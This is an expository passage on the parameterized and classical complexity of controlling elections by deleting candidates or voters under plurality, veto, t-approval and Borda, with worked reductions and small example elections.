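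These times are also why the algorithm doesn't conflict with the NP-completeness of the general problem. The reduction from the friendship problem creates a ballot for every friendship, so a network with 300 people who are all friends with each other produces at least 44,850 voters. The algorithm would then have to try at least 2⁴⁴⁸⁵⁰ guesses.

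## Veto and t-approval with few voters: why that algorithm fails

The plurality algorithm works because, once the chair has guessed which voters will vote for p, every further deletion is forced. Under veto, and under t-approval when t is at least 2, the chair must still choose which candidates to delete after guessing. Chen and colleagues proved that constructive candidate deletion is W[1]-hard in the number of voters under these rules, so it has no FPT algorithm unless FPT = W[1].

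### Where the chair has to choose

Consider a veto election with three voters and four candidates.

| Voter | Ballot, best candidate first |
|---|---|
| 1 | x y z p |
| 2 | p z x y |
| 3 | p x y z |

Nobody vetoes x, and the other three candidates have one veto each, so x wins. The chair can make p a winner by deleting x, which leaves p, y and z tied. Deleting y works just as well, because voter 2's veto then passes to x, and p, x and z tie.

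Under veto, the dangerous rivals are those with too few vetoes. The chair can delete such a rival, or keep it and give it more vetoes by deleting candidates ranked below it. With hundreds of candidates, each of these choices changes the vetoes of many others. The chair has no such choice under plurality, where a rival with too many points must be deleted.

Under t-approval, deleting candidates never takes points from those who remain, so the chair must still delete any rival who has more points than p will end up with. The difficulty is in the earlier step of getting p a voter's point. When t is at least 2, p gets the point if at most t − 1 of the candidates that voter prefers to p remain, so the chair must decide which of them to keep.

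In the seven-voter election, voter 4's ballot is a b p c. Under 2-approval, p gains voter 4's point if the chair deletes either a or b. If the chair deletes a, b beats p by 6 points to 5, and if the chair deletes b, a beats p by 6 to 4. Longer ballots give the chair far more options. If a voter ranks 100 candidates above p, the chair can gain that voter's point for p under 3-approval by keeping any one of 4,950 pairs of those candidates and deleting the other 98.

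### A limit on the number of survivors

Under veto, if p starts with at least one veto and there are few voters, p can win only if few candidates remain. Plurality has no such limit. Let v be the number of vetoes against p before any deletions. If v is 0, p already wins. Otherwise p will end up with at least v vetoes, and to win, p needs every other remaining candidate to have at least as many. Since n voters cast only n vetoes, at most n/v candidates can remain, including p.

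In the seven-voter election, p starts with 2 vetoes, so at most three candidates can survive.

| Deleted | p | a | b | c | Outcome under veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | a and b tie |
| a | 2 | – | 1 | 4 | b wins |
| b | 3 | 1 | – | 3 | a wins |
| c | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | a and b tie |
| a, b | 3 | – | – | 4 | p wins |
| a, c | 4 | – | 3 | – | b wins |
| b, c | 4 | 3 | – | – | a wins |

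With three candidates left, p could win only if p received 2 of the seven vetoes and the other two candidates received 2 and 3. No single deletion produces this split. Deleting c raises a and b to 2 vetoes each, equal to p's original total, but voter 4 then vetoes p, which gives p 3.

Now suppose seven voters rank 100 candidates and p again starts with 2 vetoes. p can win only if at most three candidates remain, so the chair needs a budget of at least 97 deletions. With a budget of 99, the chair can delete everyone except p. Only budgets of 97 and 98 require a search, for one or two remaining rivals who each have at least as many vetoes as p.

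The simplest approximation, deleting every candidate except p, has a very weak guarantee in general, but under veto it uses at most n/v − 1 more deletions than necessary, which is two in this example. When there are many more candidates than voters, a nearly optimal deletion under veto is therefore trivial to find, and the hard part is avoiding the last few unnecessary deletions. Bui and colleagues studied approximation for plurality but not for veto.

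The number of sets to check depends heavily on v. With seven voters and 100 candidates, the possible sets of survivors are as follows.

| Vetoes against p at the start | Most survivors, including p | Sets to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | about 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 3 | 4,951 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

The more vetoes p starts with, the easier the computation, even with many voters. If 250 of 1,000 voters veto p, at most four candidates can remain if p is to win, and with 100 candidates there are 161,800 sets to check. In general, if p starts with at least a fixed share of the vetoes, the chair can find the best deletion in polynomial time, however many voters there are.

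If p has to win alone, each rival needs at least one more veto than p, so the limit falls to (n + 1)/(v + 1). In the seven-voter election, that allows only two survivors.

### The hardness proof for veto

The hard elections must therefore be ones in which n/v, the limit on survivors, can grow. Chen and colleagues construct them from Multi-Colored Clique. This problem starts with a network of points, called vertices, joined by connections, called edges. Each vertex has one of h colours, and the task is to choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. We can ignore edges between vertices of the same colour, since a solution never uses them.

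The election has three kinds of candidate:

- the chair's favourite, p;
- a vertex candidate for each vertex;
- two edge candidates, (u, v) and (v, u), for each edge between two vertices u and v.

The chair is meant to keep p, the candidates for the h vertices of a solution, and both candidates for each edge between those vertices. Let H = h(h − 1), the number of ordered pairs of different colours. The chair then keeps h + H = h² candidates besides p, and the budget is exactly large enough to delete all the others.

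The voters fall into four groups. On each ballot, only p and the candidates below p matter, because no candidate above p can receive that ballot's veto while p remains.

| Group | Number of voters | Candidates below p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2H − (h − 1) for each colour | all vertices of that colour |
| 2 | 2H − 1 for each ordered pair of colours | all edge candidates between the two colours |
| 3 | 2 for each ordered pair of colours (i, j) | the vertices of colour i and the edge candidates leading from them to colour j |
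| 4 | 2H | nobody |

There are 2H(H + h + 1) voters in total. For h = 3, H is 6 and the groups have 30, 66, 12 and 12 voters, which makes 120.

Only group 4 vetoes p at the start, so v = 2H. The survivor limit n/v is therefore H + h + 1 = h² + 1, which is also the fewest candidates the chair can keep within the budget. So if p wins, exactly h² + 1 candidates survive, and each has exactly 2H vetoes. For h = 3, ten candidates survive with 12 vetoes each.

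The construction also depends on the order of the candidates below p. In group 1, all voters for a colour list its vertices in the same fixed order. In group 2, the voters list the edges between two colours in a fixed order, with the two candidates for each edge next to each other. Of the two, voters for the pair (i, j) put the candidate leading from i to j first, and voters for (j, i) put the other one first.

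The two voters in group 3 for each ordered pair tie edges to vertices. They go through the vertices in the same order as group 1, but one lists each vertex just above its edge candidates and the other lists it just below them. Suppose colour i has the vertices u and w, with one edge from u to x and one from w to y, where x and y have colour j. The bottoms of the two ballots are then:

- first voter: u, (u, x), w, (w, y)
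- second voter: (u, x), u, (w, y), w

If one vertex and one edge candidate survive, the vetoes fall as follows.

| Survivors | First voter vetoes | Second voter vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| u and (u, x) | (u, x) | u |
| u and (w, y) | (w, y) | (w, y) |
| w and (u, x) | w | w |

The two vetoes go to different candidates only if the edge starts at the surviving vertex.

If the network has a solution, the intended deletion makes p a winner. Each surviving vertex candidate gets 2H − (h − 1) vetoes from group 1 and one from each of the h − 1 pairs of voters in group 3 for its colour. Each surviving edge candidate gets 2H − 1 vetoes from group 2 and one from group 3. So all surviving candidates, including p, tie with 2H vetoes each.

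Now suppose that some deletion within the budget makes p a winner. The survivors must then form a solution, for these reasons:

1. *One vertex of each colour survives.* If no vertex of some colour survived, group 1 voters would veto p, who would then have more than 2H vetoes. If two survived, every voter who ranks them below p would list them in the same order. The upper one would never receive a veto.
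2. *One edge candidate survives for each ordered pair of colours.* Since h vertices survive, there must be H surviving edge candidates. If two of them led from colour i to colour j, the one whose edge comes first would get no vetoes from group 2 and at most two from group 3, which is fewer than 2H.
3. *The two edge candidates between any two colours belong to the same edge.* If they didn't, the one whose edge comes first would again get no vetoes from group 2.
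4. *The edge connects the surviving vertices.* Each edge candidate has 2H − 1 vetoes from group 2 and needs exactly one more from group 3. The two voters in group 3 must therefore veto different candidates, which happens only if the edge starts at the surviving vertex of that colour. Applying this to both edge candidates shows that the edge connects the two surviving vertices.

An efficient algorithm for the chair's problem would therefore also solve Multi-Colored Clique. The number of voters depends only on h, not on the size of the network, as a proof of W[1]-hardness requires.

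The result shows that the power of m in the running time must keep growing as the number of voters increases, unless FPT = W[1]. It doesn't show that an election with only seven voters is hard to control, because the proof uses 1,040 voters for h = 5 and 18,180 for h = 10.

How fast the exponent must grow is less clear. A stronger common assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, implies that the exponent for Multi-Colored Clique grows in proportion to h. Since the reduction uses about 2h⁴ voters, the exponent for veto must then grow at least in proportion to the fourth root of n. Checking every possible set of survivors takes an exponent of up to about n, which leaves a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

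### An error in the original construction

The first version of this proof technique contained an error. Maushagen and Rothe showed in *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* (2016) that this version could turn a network without a solution into an election that the chair can control. Their example concerns adding candidates under plurality, for which Chen and colleagues had used the same kind of ballots.

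Originally, group 2 voters for the pair (i, j) listed only the edge candidates leading from colour i to colour j, so the two surviving edge candidates between two colours could belong to different edges. Each vertex only needed some neighbour of every other colour, and that neighbour didn't have to be the vertex the chair had kept.

The problem under veto appears in a path of six vertices coloured blue, red, green, blue, red and green in that order. No three of its vertices are all connected to one another. Suppose the chair keeps vertices 2 (red), 3 (green) and 4 (blue). Vertices 2 and 4 aren't connected, but vertex 2 has the blue neighbour 1 and vertex 4 has the red neighbour 5. With the original ballots, the chair could keep the edge candidates (2, 1) and (4, 5), along with the four for the edges 2–3 and 3–4. All ten survivors would then have 12 vetoes, and p would win even though the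 network has no solution.

Maushagen and Rothe repaired the construction by placing (v, u) next to (u, v) on the group 2 ballots, as in the proof above. If the edge between 1 and 2 comes before the one between 4 and 5, all 22 voters for red and blue in group 2 now veto (4, 5). The candidate (2, 1) then has only one veto, from group 3, and beats p.

Chen and colleagues adopted this repair in the 2017 journal version of their paper. One count in their proof for veto still matches the old ballots. They state that each edge candidate is below p on 2H − 1 ballots in group 2, but the new lists double that number. The theorem is unaffected because the order of the candidates on those ballots rules out two survivors with the same direction.

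### Extending the proof to t-approval and t-veto

Constructive candidate deletion is also W[1]-hard under t-veto and t-approval for every fixed t ≥ 2. For t-veto, Chen and colleagues add t − 1 dummy candidates at or near the bottom of every original ballot. The dummies receive all but one of each voter's vetoes, so the remaining veto works as it does under the veto rule.

To keep the chair from gaining by deleting dummies, the construction adds one more dummy, whom the original voters rank first, and doubles the number of voters. The new voters rank all t dummies last, with p just above them, so deleting any dummy would give p a veto from each new voter.

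The proof for 2-approval uses the choice described earlier. For each colour, one ballot starts with all the vertices of that colour, followed by p and then by many rivals called blockers. (In this proof, blockers are a special group of candidates, not simply those ranked above p.) To gain this voter's point, p needs the chair to delete all but one of the vertices. If the chair deletes the last one too, the point for second place goes to the first surviving blocker, who then has too many points for p to catch up. The chair must therefore keep exactly one vertex of each colour, and the hard part is choosing which one.

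Similar ballots force the chair to keep one edge candidate for each ordered pair of colours, and paired orders like those in group 3 again link edges to vertices. For h = 3, this election has 210 voters. When t is 3 or more, t − 2 extra dummies at the top of each ballot take the additional points, and further voters ensure that the chair gains nothing by deleting these dummies.

### Trying every possible result

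These problems are W[1]-hard but in XP. Chen and colleagues show this with an algorithm that guesses which t candidates will receive each voter's points or vetoes after the deletions. There are at most mᵗ possibilities for each voter and mᵗⁿ in total.

A guess determines all the scores. Under t-approval, it also determines the deletions, because for each ballot the chair must delete every other candidate ranked above a guessed one. Under t-veto, the chair must delete every other candidate ranked below a guessed one. The chair then checks whether p wins and whether the deletions fit the budget. This takes O(mᵗⁿ · m · n) time.

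Under t-veto, the chair also has to delete any candidate who has no vetoes under the guess, a step that Chen and colleagues don't spell out. In the three-voter election, the guess that the vetoes go to p, y and z requires no deletions on any ballot. But x has no vetoes and would beat p, so the chair must delete x.

The table below compares the methods for seven voters and 100 candidates, assuming that each case takes m × n = 700 steps and that a computer performs a billion steps per second.

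| Rule and method | Cases to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, guessing p's voters | 128 | under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Veto, trying sets of survivors, v = 2 | 4,951 | 3.5 milliseconds |
| Veto, trying sets of survivors, v = 1 | about 1.2 billion | 14 minutes |
| Veto, guessing every veto | 10¹⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 2-approval, guessing every point | 10²⁸ | about 2 × 10¹⁴ years |

For a committee of seven, veto may therefore be almost as easy to control as plurality if the chair tries sets of survivors. The rules differ more clearly as the number of candidates grows. Doubling it from 100 to 200 leaves plurality at 128 cases, but multiplies the number of cases by about four for the survivor method with v = 2 and by 128 for the general veto algorithm.

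The survivor method also works for t-veto, where the voters cast tn vetoes and at most tn/v candidates can survive (unless t or fewer remain, in which case they all tie). It doesn't work for t-approval, because a candidate with no points cannot beat p and so doesn't have to be deleted.

The XP algorithm depends on each voter giving points or vetoes to a fixed number of candidates. Under the Borda rule, a voter's points depend on the position of every remaining candidate, so knowing a few positions on each ballot isn't enough. Chen and colleagues show that constructive candidate deletion under Borda is NP-hard with only ten voters.

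The proof for Borda uses the problem of choosing a limited number of vertices that touch every edge in a network where each vertex has three edges. Each vertex and each edge becomes a candidate, and each edge candidate starts one point ahead of p. When a vertex is deleted, p loses five points and each edge candidate at that vertex loses six, so p catches up with all the edge candidates only if the deleted vertices touch every edge.

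Ten voters are enough because the edges of such a network can always be divided into four groups so that no two edges in the same group meet. Each group needs only two ballots to describe it, however many edges it contains, and two more voters adjust the scores. Therefore, unless P = NP, Borda has no XP algorithm of the kind that exists for veto and t-approval.

No later work appears to have improved the results for veto and t-approval by December 2026. Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026), in *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, still refer readers to Chen and colleagues for control by adding or deleting candidates. They study the related problem of whether p wins whatever the other parties do, when each party nominates exactly one of its candidates. Under t-approval and t-veto, this problem is FPT in the number of different ballots. But the result doesn't give the chair an algorithm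 for finding a deletion that makes p win, because it concerns whether other parties can stop p.

### Adding candidates instead of deleting them

The difference between plurality and veto disappears if the chair adds candidates instead of deleting them. The voters already have preferences over a pool of possible entrants, and the chair may admit at most k of them. Chen and colleagues show that making p win this way is W[1]-hard in the number of voters under both rules.

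Plurality becomes hard because adding candidates gives the chair a choice that deleting them does not. To give p the vote on a ballot, the chair must delete everyone ranked above p, but to take a vote away from a rival d, the chair can add any one of the candidates ranked above d. The new candidate may then collect too many votes, but the chair can correct this by adding another.

The proof again uses Multi-Colored Clique. At first only p and d stand, and with h = 3, candidate d leads p by 30 points to 3. If the network has a solution, the chair can add the solution's three vertex candidates and six edge candidates, after which all 11 candidates have 3 points each. To adapt this to veto, Chen and colleagues swap p and d on every ballot and then reverse each ballot. Candidate p then starts with 30 vetoes and d with 3, and adding the same nine candidates leaves every candidate with 3 vetoes.

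Under veto, if the final election has more candidates than voters, some candidate has no vetoes, so p can win only by having none as well. Chen and colleagues point out that freeing p from all vetoes is FPT in the number of voters. The hard cases are those in which the chair adds only a few candidates from a large pool, where the difficulty, as with deletion, is finding a small, balanced set.

Researchers already knew that plurality and veto differ on another problem, manipulation, in which a group of voters misreport their preferences to make a candidate win. When votes are weighted, manipulation is easy under plurality but NP-complete under veto with three or more candidates. Maushagen and Rothe therefore asked whether the two rules also differ when the chair splits the candidates or voters into two groups that hold separate first rounds. In every case they settled, splitting the candidates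 is hard and splitting the voters is easy under both rules. However, their classification doesn't limit the number of voters, and without such a limit, deleting candidates is also equally hard under both rules.

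## Deleting candidates to stop someone from winning, and deleting them in groups

A chair who only wants to keep d from winning needs just one surviving rival to overtake d. That rival can be anyone and doesn't have to win, which makes the problem easier when there are few voters. But under plurality with many voters, it can be NP-hard to find any successful deletion, whereas a chair who wants p to win can always delete everyone else.

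### When rivals split the vote

Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a small plurality election in which deleting candidates can stop the original winner from winning. The ballots are as follows, with the candidates renamed.

| Number of voters | Ballot, best candidate first |
|---|---|
| 3 | d a b c |
| 2 | a c b d |
| 2 | b c a d |

Candidate d wins with 3 points because the other four voters split between a and b. No single deletion changes the winner. For example, if the chair deletes b, b's two votes go to c, not to a. Deleting any two of the three rivals gives all four votes to the remaining rival, who beats d by 4 to 3.

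Approval voting is immune to this type of control, and so is Condorcet voting, in which a candidate must beat every opponent head to head to win. Under both rules, a candidate who wins alone still wins alone after other candidates are deleted. Plurality lacks this property because a deleted candidate's votes pass to others, who may then overtake the winner.

### The Hitting Set construction

With many voters, the chair's problem under plurality is NP-complete. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove this by a reduction from Hitting Set. Given e elements and s sets of those elements, Hitting Set asks whether some q elements include at least one member of every set. The candidates are the elements, the target d, and one serious rival, w.

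| Kind of ballot | Number | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots for d | 2(e − q) + 2s(q + 1) + 4 | d, then w, then everyone else |
| Ballots for w | 2s(q + 1) + 5 | w, then d, then everyone else |
| Set ballots | 2(q + 1) for each set | the members of the set, then d, then everyone else |
| Element ballots | 2 for each element | this element, then w, then everyone else |

At the start, d leads w by 2(e − q) − 1 points. Each deleted element gives w two points, so the chair must delete at least e − q elements for w to overtake d.

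But if a set loses all its members, its ballots pass to d, who gains 2(q + 1) points. Without that gain, w could lead d by at most 2q + 1 points, even if the chair deleted every element, so a single emptied set keeps d ahead. Candidate w can therefore win only if at most q elements survive and every set still has a member, which means the survivors form a hitting set.

No other route works. The elements have too few points to catch d, and deleting w hands w's votes to d.

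With the elements 1, 2 and 3, the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and q = 1, the election has five candidates and 43 voters.

| Surviving elements | Points for d | Points for w | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 16 | 13 | d wins |
| 2, 3 | 16 | 15 | d wins |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | w wins |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | d wins |
| none | 24 | 19 | d wins |

Only element 2 belongs to both sets, so keeping 2 and deleting 1 and 3 is the only way to stop d. As long as w remains a candidate, d's score is even and w's is odd, so the two never tie. The proof therefore works whether or not a tie counts as a win.

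### Why no approximation exists

The argument above holds for any budget, because d loses only if the surviving elements form a hitting set of at most q elements, however many candidates the chair deletes. Bui and colleagues use this to show that the problem remains NP-complete when the chair may delete any number of candidates.

An approximation algorithm may delete far more candidates than necessary, but it must return a successful deletion whenever one exists. It would therefore decide whether a successful deletion exists, which is an NP-complete problem. So unless P = NP, no approximation algorithm exists for destructive candidate deletion under plurality, whatever its ratio.

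In this respect, stopping a candidate is harder than making one win, because deleting everyone else would leave d the winner.

Lin extended the NP-hardness result to t-approval and t-veto by adding buffer candidates, placed so that deleting them doesn't help the rival against d. The approximation result doesn't carry over so directly. If t is at least 2 and a tie is enough to stop d, the chair can always force a tie by leaving only t candidates, which again gives a ratio of at most m.

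### Few voters: checking one rival at a time

Destructive candidate deletion is FPT under every t-approval and t-veto rule when parameterized by the number of voters. The chair can try each rival w and check only whether deletions can put w ahead of d, because d still loses if a third candidate scores more than w. A chair who wants p to win has to prevent every remaining candidate from finishing ahead of p, which makes the constructive problem W[1]-hard under all these rules except plurality.

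For plurality, Chen and colleagues adapt their constructive algorithm:

1. Choose a rival w and a set of voters who all prefer w to d.
2. Delete every candidate whom at least one of these voters prefers to w.
3. Accept if w now has more points than d and the deletions are within the budget. Otherwise, try the next combination.

As in the constructive case, this misses no solution, because the right guess leads only to deletions that belong to the solution, and the solution's other deletions cannot lower d's score.

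In the seven-voter election above, the chair can choose a as the rival and guess the four voters who prefer a to d. Two of them rank b and c above a, so the chair deletes b and c, and a wins by 4 to 3.

Under veto, the chair instead guesses which voters will veto d, deletes everyone ranked below d on their ballots, and checks whether any remaining candidate has fewer vetoes than d. In the earlier three-voter election, with the ballots x y z p, p z x y and p x y z, candidate x wins with no vetoes. If the chair guesses that the second and third voters will veto x, it must delete y and z. Then x has two vetoes and p has one, so x loses.

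Veto is easier to control than plurality for this goal, because its algorithm takes O(m · n · 2ⁿ) time and the plurality algorithm takes O(m² · n · 2ⁿ). The factor of m disappears under veto because the deletions don't depend on the rival, so the chair can compare d with all the survivors at once. With 300 candidates, 20 voters and a billion steps per second, the veto algorithm takes about six seconds and the plurality algorithm about half an hour, ignoring constant factors.

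### Sorting candidates into types

As in the constructive case, guessing who gets a point doesn't determine the deletions when t is at least 2. Chen and colleagues deal with this by sorting the candidates into types.

For a given rival w, a voter can rank another candidate above both d and w, between them, or below both. A candidate's type is the list of its positions across all n voters, so there are at most 3ⁿ types. Deleting either of two candidates of the same type has the same effect on d and w, so the chair only has to decide how many candidates of each type to delete.

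Next, the chair guesses for each voter whether d and w will both score, neither will, or only the one she prefers. The chair keeps only guesses that give w more points than d. Each guess limits how many candidates can survive. Suppose a ballot under 2-approval is f g d h w, and the chair guesses that only d scores on it. Then at most one of f and g may survive, or d would miss the top two. At least one of f, g and h must survive, or w would enter the top two.

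Together, these limits form an integer program, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Here the numbers count the deletions of each type, and their total may not exceed k. A 1983 theorem by Hendrik Lenstra implies that such a program can be solved in FPT time when the number of variables depends only on n. For t-veto, the chair reverses the ballots and counts vetoes instead of points.

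The resulting time bound is m · 4ⁿ · (3ⁿ)^(3ⁿ) times a polynomial. The last factor is about 387 million for two voters and about 4 × 10³⁸ for three, so the bound is of theoretical interest only. The simpler method of guessing which t candidates will score on each ballot also works for the destructive goal. With three voters, 100 candidates and t = 2, it needs only 10¹² guesses, and the FPT bound is smaller only with millions of candidates.

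The programs can be much smaller than the bound suggests, because most types may be empty. Seven voters allow 2,187 types, but if there are 100 candidates, the 98 other than d and w can belong to at most 98 of them. The chair might still have to solve more than 200,000 programs, one for each combination of rival and guess. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a direct FPT algorithm could avoid integer programming.

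The two goals differ even more in difficulty under other rules. Under Borda, making p win is NP-hard with only ten voters, while stopping d takes polynomial time with any number of voters. Stopping d is easier because deleting a candidate y changes the gap between w's and d's scores by a fixed amount. The deletion gives w a point on d for every voter who ranks d above y and y above w, and takes one away for every voter who ranks w above y and y above d. These changes add up, so the chair can delete the k candidates whose removal helps w most, leaving out any whose removal doesn't help.

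### Deleting candidates in groups

So far, the chair could delete candidates one by one. Chen and colleagues also study a version in which deleting one candidate removes others too. For example, a hiring committee that rejects an applicant for having too few publications may also have to reject everyone with fewer. Similarly, holidaymakers who rule out a hotel as too expensive may also have to rule out those that cost more.

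In this model, each candidate is assigned a bundle that contains the candidate and possibly others. Deleting a candidate removes the whole bundle but counts as one deletion. Bundles may overlap, but deleting one bundle doesn't trigger the deletion of its other members' bundles. The chair can't delete a bundle that contains p in the constructive case or d in the destructive case.

With bundles, making p win is NP-hard even if there is only one voter. The proof uses Set Cover, the problem of choosing at most h sets from a collection so that together they contain every element. Each element and each set becomes a candidate. A set's bundle contains the set and its elements, and an element's bundle contains only that element. The single voter ranks the elements first, then p, then the sets.

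Under plurality, p wins only if the chair removes every element. Striking an element is never better than striking a set that contains it, so p can win with h strikes exactly when h sets cover all the elements.

For example, take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {2, 3, 4, 5}. The ballot is 1 2 3 4 5 6 p A B C. Deleting A and B also removes all six elements, so p wins, even though neither A nor B was a threat to p. If the chair starts by deleting C, which has the largest bundle, 1 and 6 remain and the chair needs two more deletions.

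The same proof works for every rule that elects a sole voter's first choice, including Borda and maximin. Chen and colleagues adapt it to t-approval and t-veto. Under veto, for instance, the voter ranks p last, so p can win only if every other candidate is deleted. The chair uses some of the sets to remove the elements, then removes the remaining sets with one more deletion, that of an extra candidate at the top of the ranking whose bundle contains all the sets.

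### Why overlapping bundles matter

When bundles overlap, each guess in the plurality algorithm still determines which candidates the chair must delete, but the chair also has to choose which bundles to use to delete them. This choice can be as hard as Set Cover, even with one voter.

If every candidate belonged to exactly one group and the chair could only delete whole groups, the chair would not have to choose which group to delete to remove a candidate. The plurality algorithm would still work, with the chair deleting a candidate's whole group whenever that candidate had to be removed. Chen and colleagues note that their hardness proofs don't apply to this simpler model.

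The committee example is also easy if the committee uses only one criterion. If striking an applicant also removes everyone with the same number of publications or fewer, each bundle contains all the smaller ones. Striking several applicants then has the same effect as striking only the one with the largest bundle, so the chair has at most m cut-offs to try. With two criteria, there are roughly m² combinations of cut-offs, which is still few enough to check when there are a few hundred applicants. The hardness proof requires bundles that overlap in many different ways, as they might if each applicant were rejected for a different reason.

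### Bundles and the destructive goal

Bundles also make it hard to stop d from winning when there are only a few voters. The following table lists the numbers of voters for which Chen and colleagues prove NP-hardness. Under the Copeland rule, candidates earn a point for each opponent they beat head to head.

| Rule | Making p win | Stopping d |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 3 |
| t-approval, t ≥ 2 | 1 | 2 |
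| Veto and t-veto | 1 | 1 |
| Borda | 1 | 2 |
| Copeland | 1 | 3 |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 |

Under plurality, three is the smallest possible number if ties count as wins. A winner among one or two voters is someone's first choice and keeps that vote whatever the chair deletes, so a rival can at best tie. The proof for three voters uses these ballots:

- Voter 1: all the elements, then w, then all the sets, then d.
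- Voter 2: d, then all the elements, then w, then all the sets.
- Voter 3: w, then d, then all the elements, then all the sets.

At first, d, w and the top element have one point each. Deleting w would give d a second point, and no element can get more than one point while w or d is present. So d loses only if w gains the first voter's point. For that, the chair must remove every element, which again amounts to solving Set Cover.

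Under t-approval with t at least 2, two voters are enough because w can score on both ballots while d scores on only one. Under veto, one voter is enough. She ranks the sets first, then d, then the elements. Once the chair has removed all the elements, she vetoes d, while at least one set remains without a veto.

Under Borda, a chair who can delete candidates individually can find the best way to stop d by adding up the effects of each deletion, even with millions of voters. Bundles make the problem NP-hard even with only two voters, because the effects of overlapping bundles can't simply be added together.

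Under plurality, stopping d by adding bundles of candidates is easier than by deleting them, and the adding problem remains FPT in the number of voters. One added candidate is enough to take a vote from d, so the added bundles only have to cover a chosen set of ballots, and n voters allow only 2ⁿ such sets.

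## Deleting voters: which scoring rules are easy

Deleting a voter doesn't change anyone else's ballot, so under plurality and veto it is easy to find the fewest deletions that let candidate p win, however many voters and candidates there are. Deleting candidates is NP-complete under both rules. Deleting voters becomes NP-complete only when each ballot affects more candidates, starting with 3-approval and 4-veto. Below, a tie counts as a win for p unless p has to win alone.

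### Counting deletions under plurality and veto

Under plurality, the chair never gains from deleting a voter who supports p. Deleting any other voter takes one point from one rival. A rival who leads p by three points must therefore lose three voters, and none of those deletions helps against any other rival. The minimum number of deletions is the sum of the rivals' leads over p. If p has to win alone, each rival with at least as many points as p must lose one more voter.

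Under veto, the chair deletes voters who veto p. Each deletion removes one of p's vetoes without changing the rivals' totals, so the chair must delete as many voters as p has vetoes beyond those of the least-vetoed rival. If p already has the fewest vetoes, the chair needs no deletions. Lin notes that greedy algorithms of this kind solve both problems.

In the seven-voter election, p has 2 plurality points and a has 3, so the chair can make p tie for the win by deleting one of voters 3, 4 and 5, who rank a first. Under veto, p has 2 vetoes, from voters 3 and 5, while a and b have 1 each, so deleting either voter 3 or voter 5 is enough. Deleting voter 3, whose ballot is a b c p, therefore works under both rules.

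### Ballots as edges and triples

Under t-approval, the ballots worth deleting are those that don't approve p. Deleting one leaves p's score unchanged and takes a point from t rivals. When t is at least 2, one deletion can help against several rivals at once, so the chair has to choose ballots for their combined effect.

The seven voters give p 3 points under 2-approval, a 5, b 4 and c 2, so a must lose 2 points and b must lose 1. Of the four voters who don't approve p, voters 3 and 4 approve a and b, and voters 5 and 7 approve a and c. The chair must delete two voters to bring a down to 3 points. Any two of these four will do except 5 and 7, because deleting them would leave b with 4 points.

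The problem can be represented as a network in which each rival is a node and each useful ballot is an edge between the two rivals it approves. The chair wants the smallest set of edges in which every leading rival has at least one edge for each point it must lose. Computer scientists call such a set an edge cover.

To find the smallest edge cover, the chair can look for ballots whose deletion takes a needed point from each of two rivals. In the example, a and b must lose 3 points between them. Deleting voter 3 removes two of these points, and one more deletion removes the last. In general, the minimum number of deletions is the total number of points to remove minus the largest number of deletions that can each remove two points without any rival losing more than necessary. Finding that largest number is a matching problem, which has had polynomial-time algorithms since the 1960s.

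Choosing double removals one at a time can use more deletions than necessary. Suppose five voters approve the pairs a and b, b and c, c and d, d and x, and a and p. Then a, b, c and d have 2 points each, and p and x have 1. If the chair first deletes the ballot for b and c, a and d still lead, and no single ballot approves both, so the chair needs three deletions in total. Two are enough if the chair instead deletes the ballots for a and b and for c and d. Matching algorithms can find this solution even after choosing the ballot for b and c, because they can undo that choice and take the other two ballots instead.

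Under 3-approval, deleting a useful ballot takes a point from each of three rivals, so the edges become triples, and the problem is NP-complete. Lin's proof uses Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether some q triples from a given collection contain each of 3q elements exactly once. Each element becomes a rival who leads p by one point, and each triple becomes a ballot that approves its three elements. Other ballots set the starting scores, and each of them approves either p or at most two elements. The chair can delete at most q ballots and has to remove 3q points, one from each of these rivals, so every deletion must remove three points and no two deleted ballots may share an element.

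### Why veto allows one more place

Under t-veto, a ballot worth deleting vetoes p and t − 1 rivals. Deleting it also removes a veto from each of those rivals, which the chair doesn't want.

Suppose p has v vetoes and v is larger than the budget k. The chair may as well delete exactly k voters who veto p, because no rival gains on p when such a voter leaves. This leaves p with v − k vetoes. For p to win, a rival with r vetoes can lose at most r − (v − k) of them. The chair must therefore find k ballots that veto p and respect all these limits, which is a packing problem rather than a covering problem.

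With four candidates, 2-veto is the same rule as 2-approval, and deleting voters doesn't change the number of candidates, so we can also analyse the seven-voter election by counting vetoes. Candidate p has 4 vetoes, a has 2, b has 3 and c has 5. Deleting one voter would leave p with at least 3 vetoes, still more than a. Deleting two voters who veto p leaves p with 2, so a can't lose any vetoes, b can lose at most one and c can lose at most three. Voters 3 and 4 veto p and c, and voters 5 and 7 veto p and b. As before, the chair can delete any two of these four voters except the pair 5 and 7.

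| Rule | What a useful deletion removes | Chair's task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a point from one rival | counting | easy |
| 2-approval | a point from each of two rivals | covering with edges | easy |
| 3-approval | a point from each of three rivals | covering with triples | NP-complete |
| Veto | a veto from p | counting | easy |
| 2-veto | a veto from p and one rival | counting | easy |
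| 3-veto | a veto from p and two rivals | packing edges | easy |
| 4-veto | a veto from p and three rivals | packing triples | NP-complete |

The problem is also NP-complete for larger values of t. Lin reuses constructions for 3-approval and 4-veto from proofs about bribery, in which the chair changes votes instead of deleting them. The printed starting scores don't work for deletion because they were chosen for elections where bribed voters add points or vetoes. Under 3-approval, for example, p starts q points too low. Correcting the starting scores repairs both proofs, and a later classification of all pure scoring rules covers the same cases.

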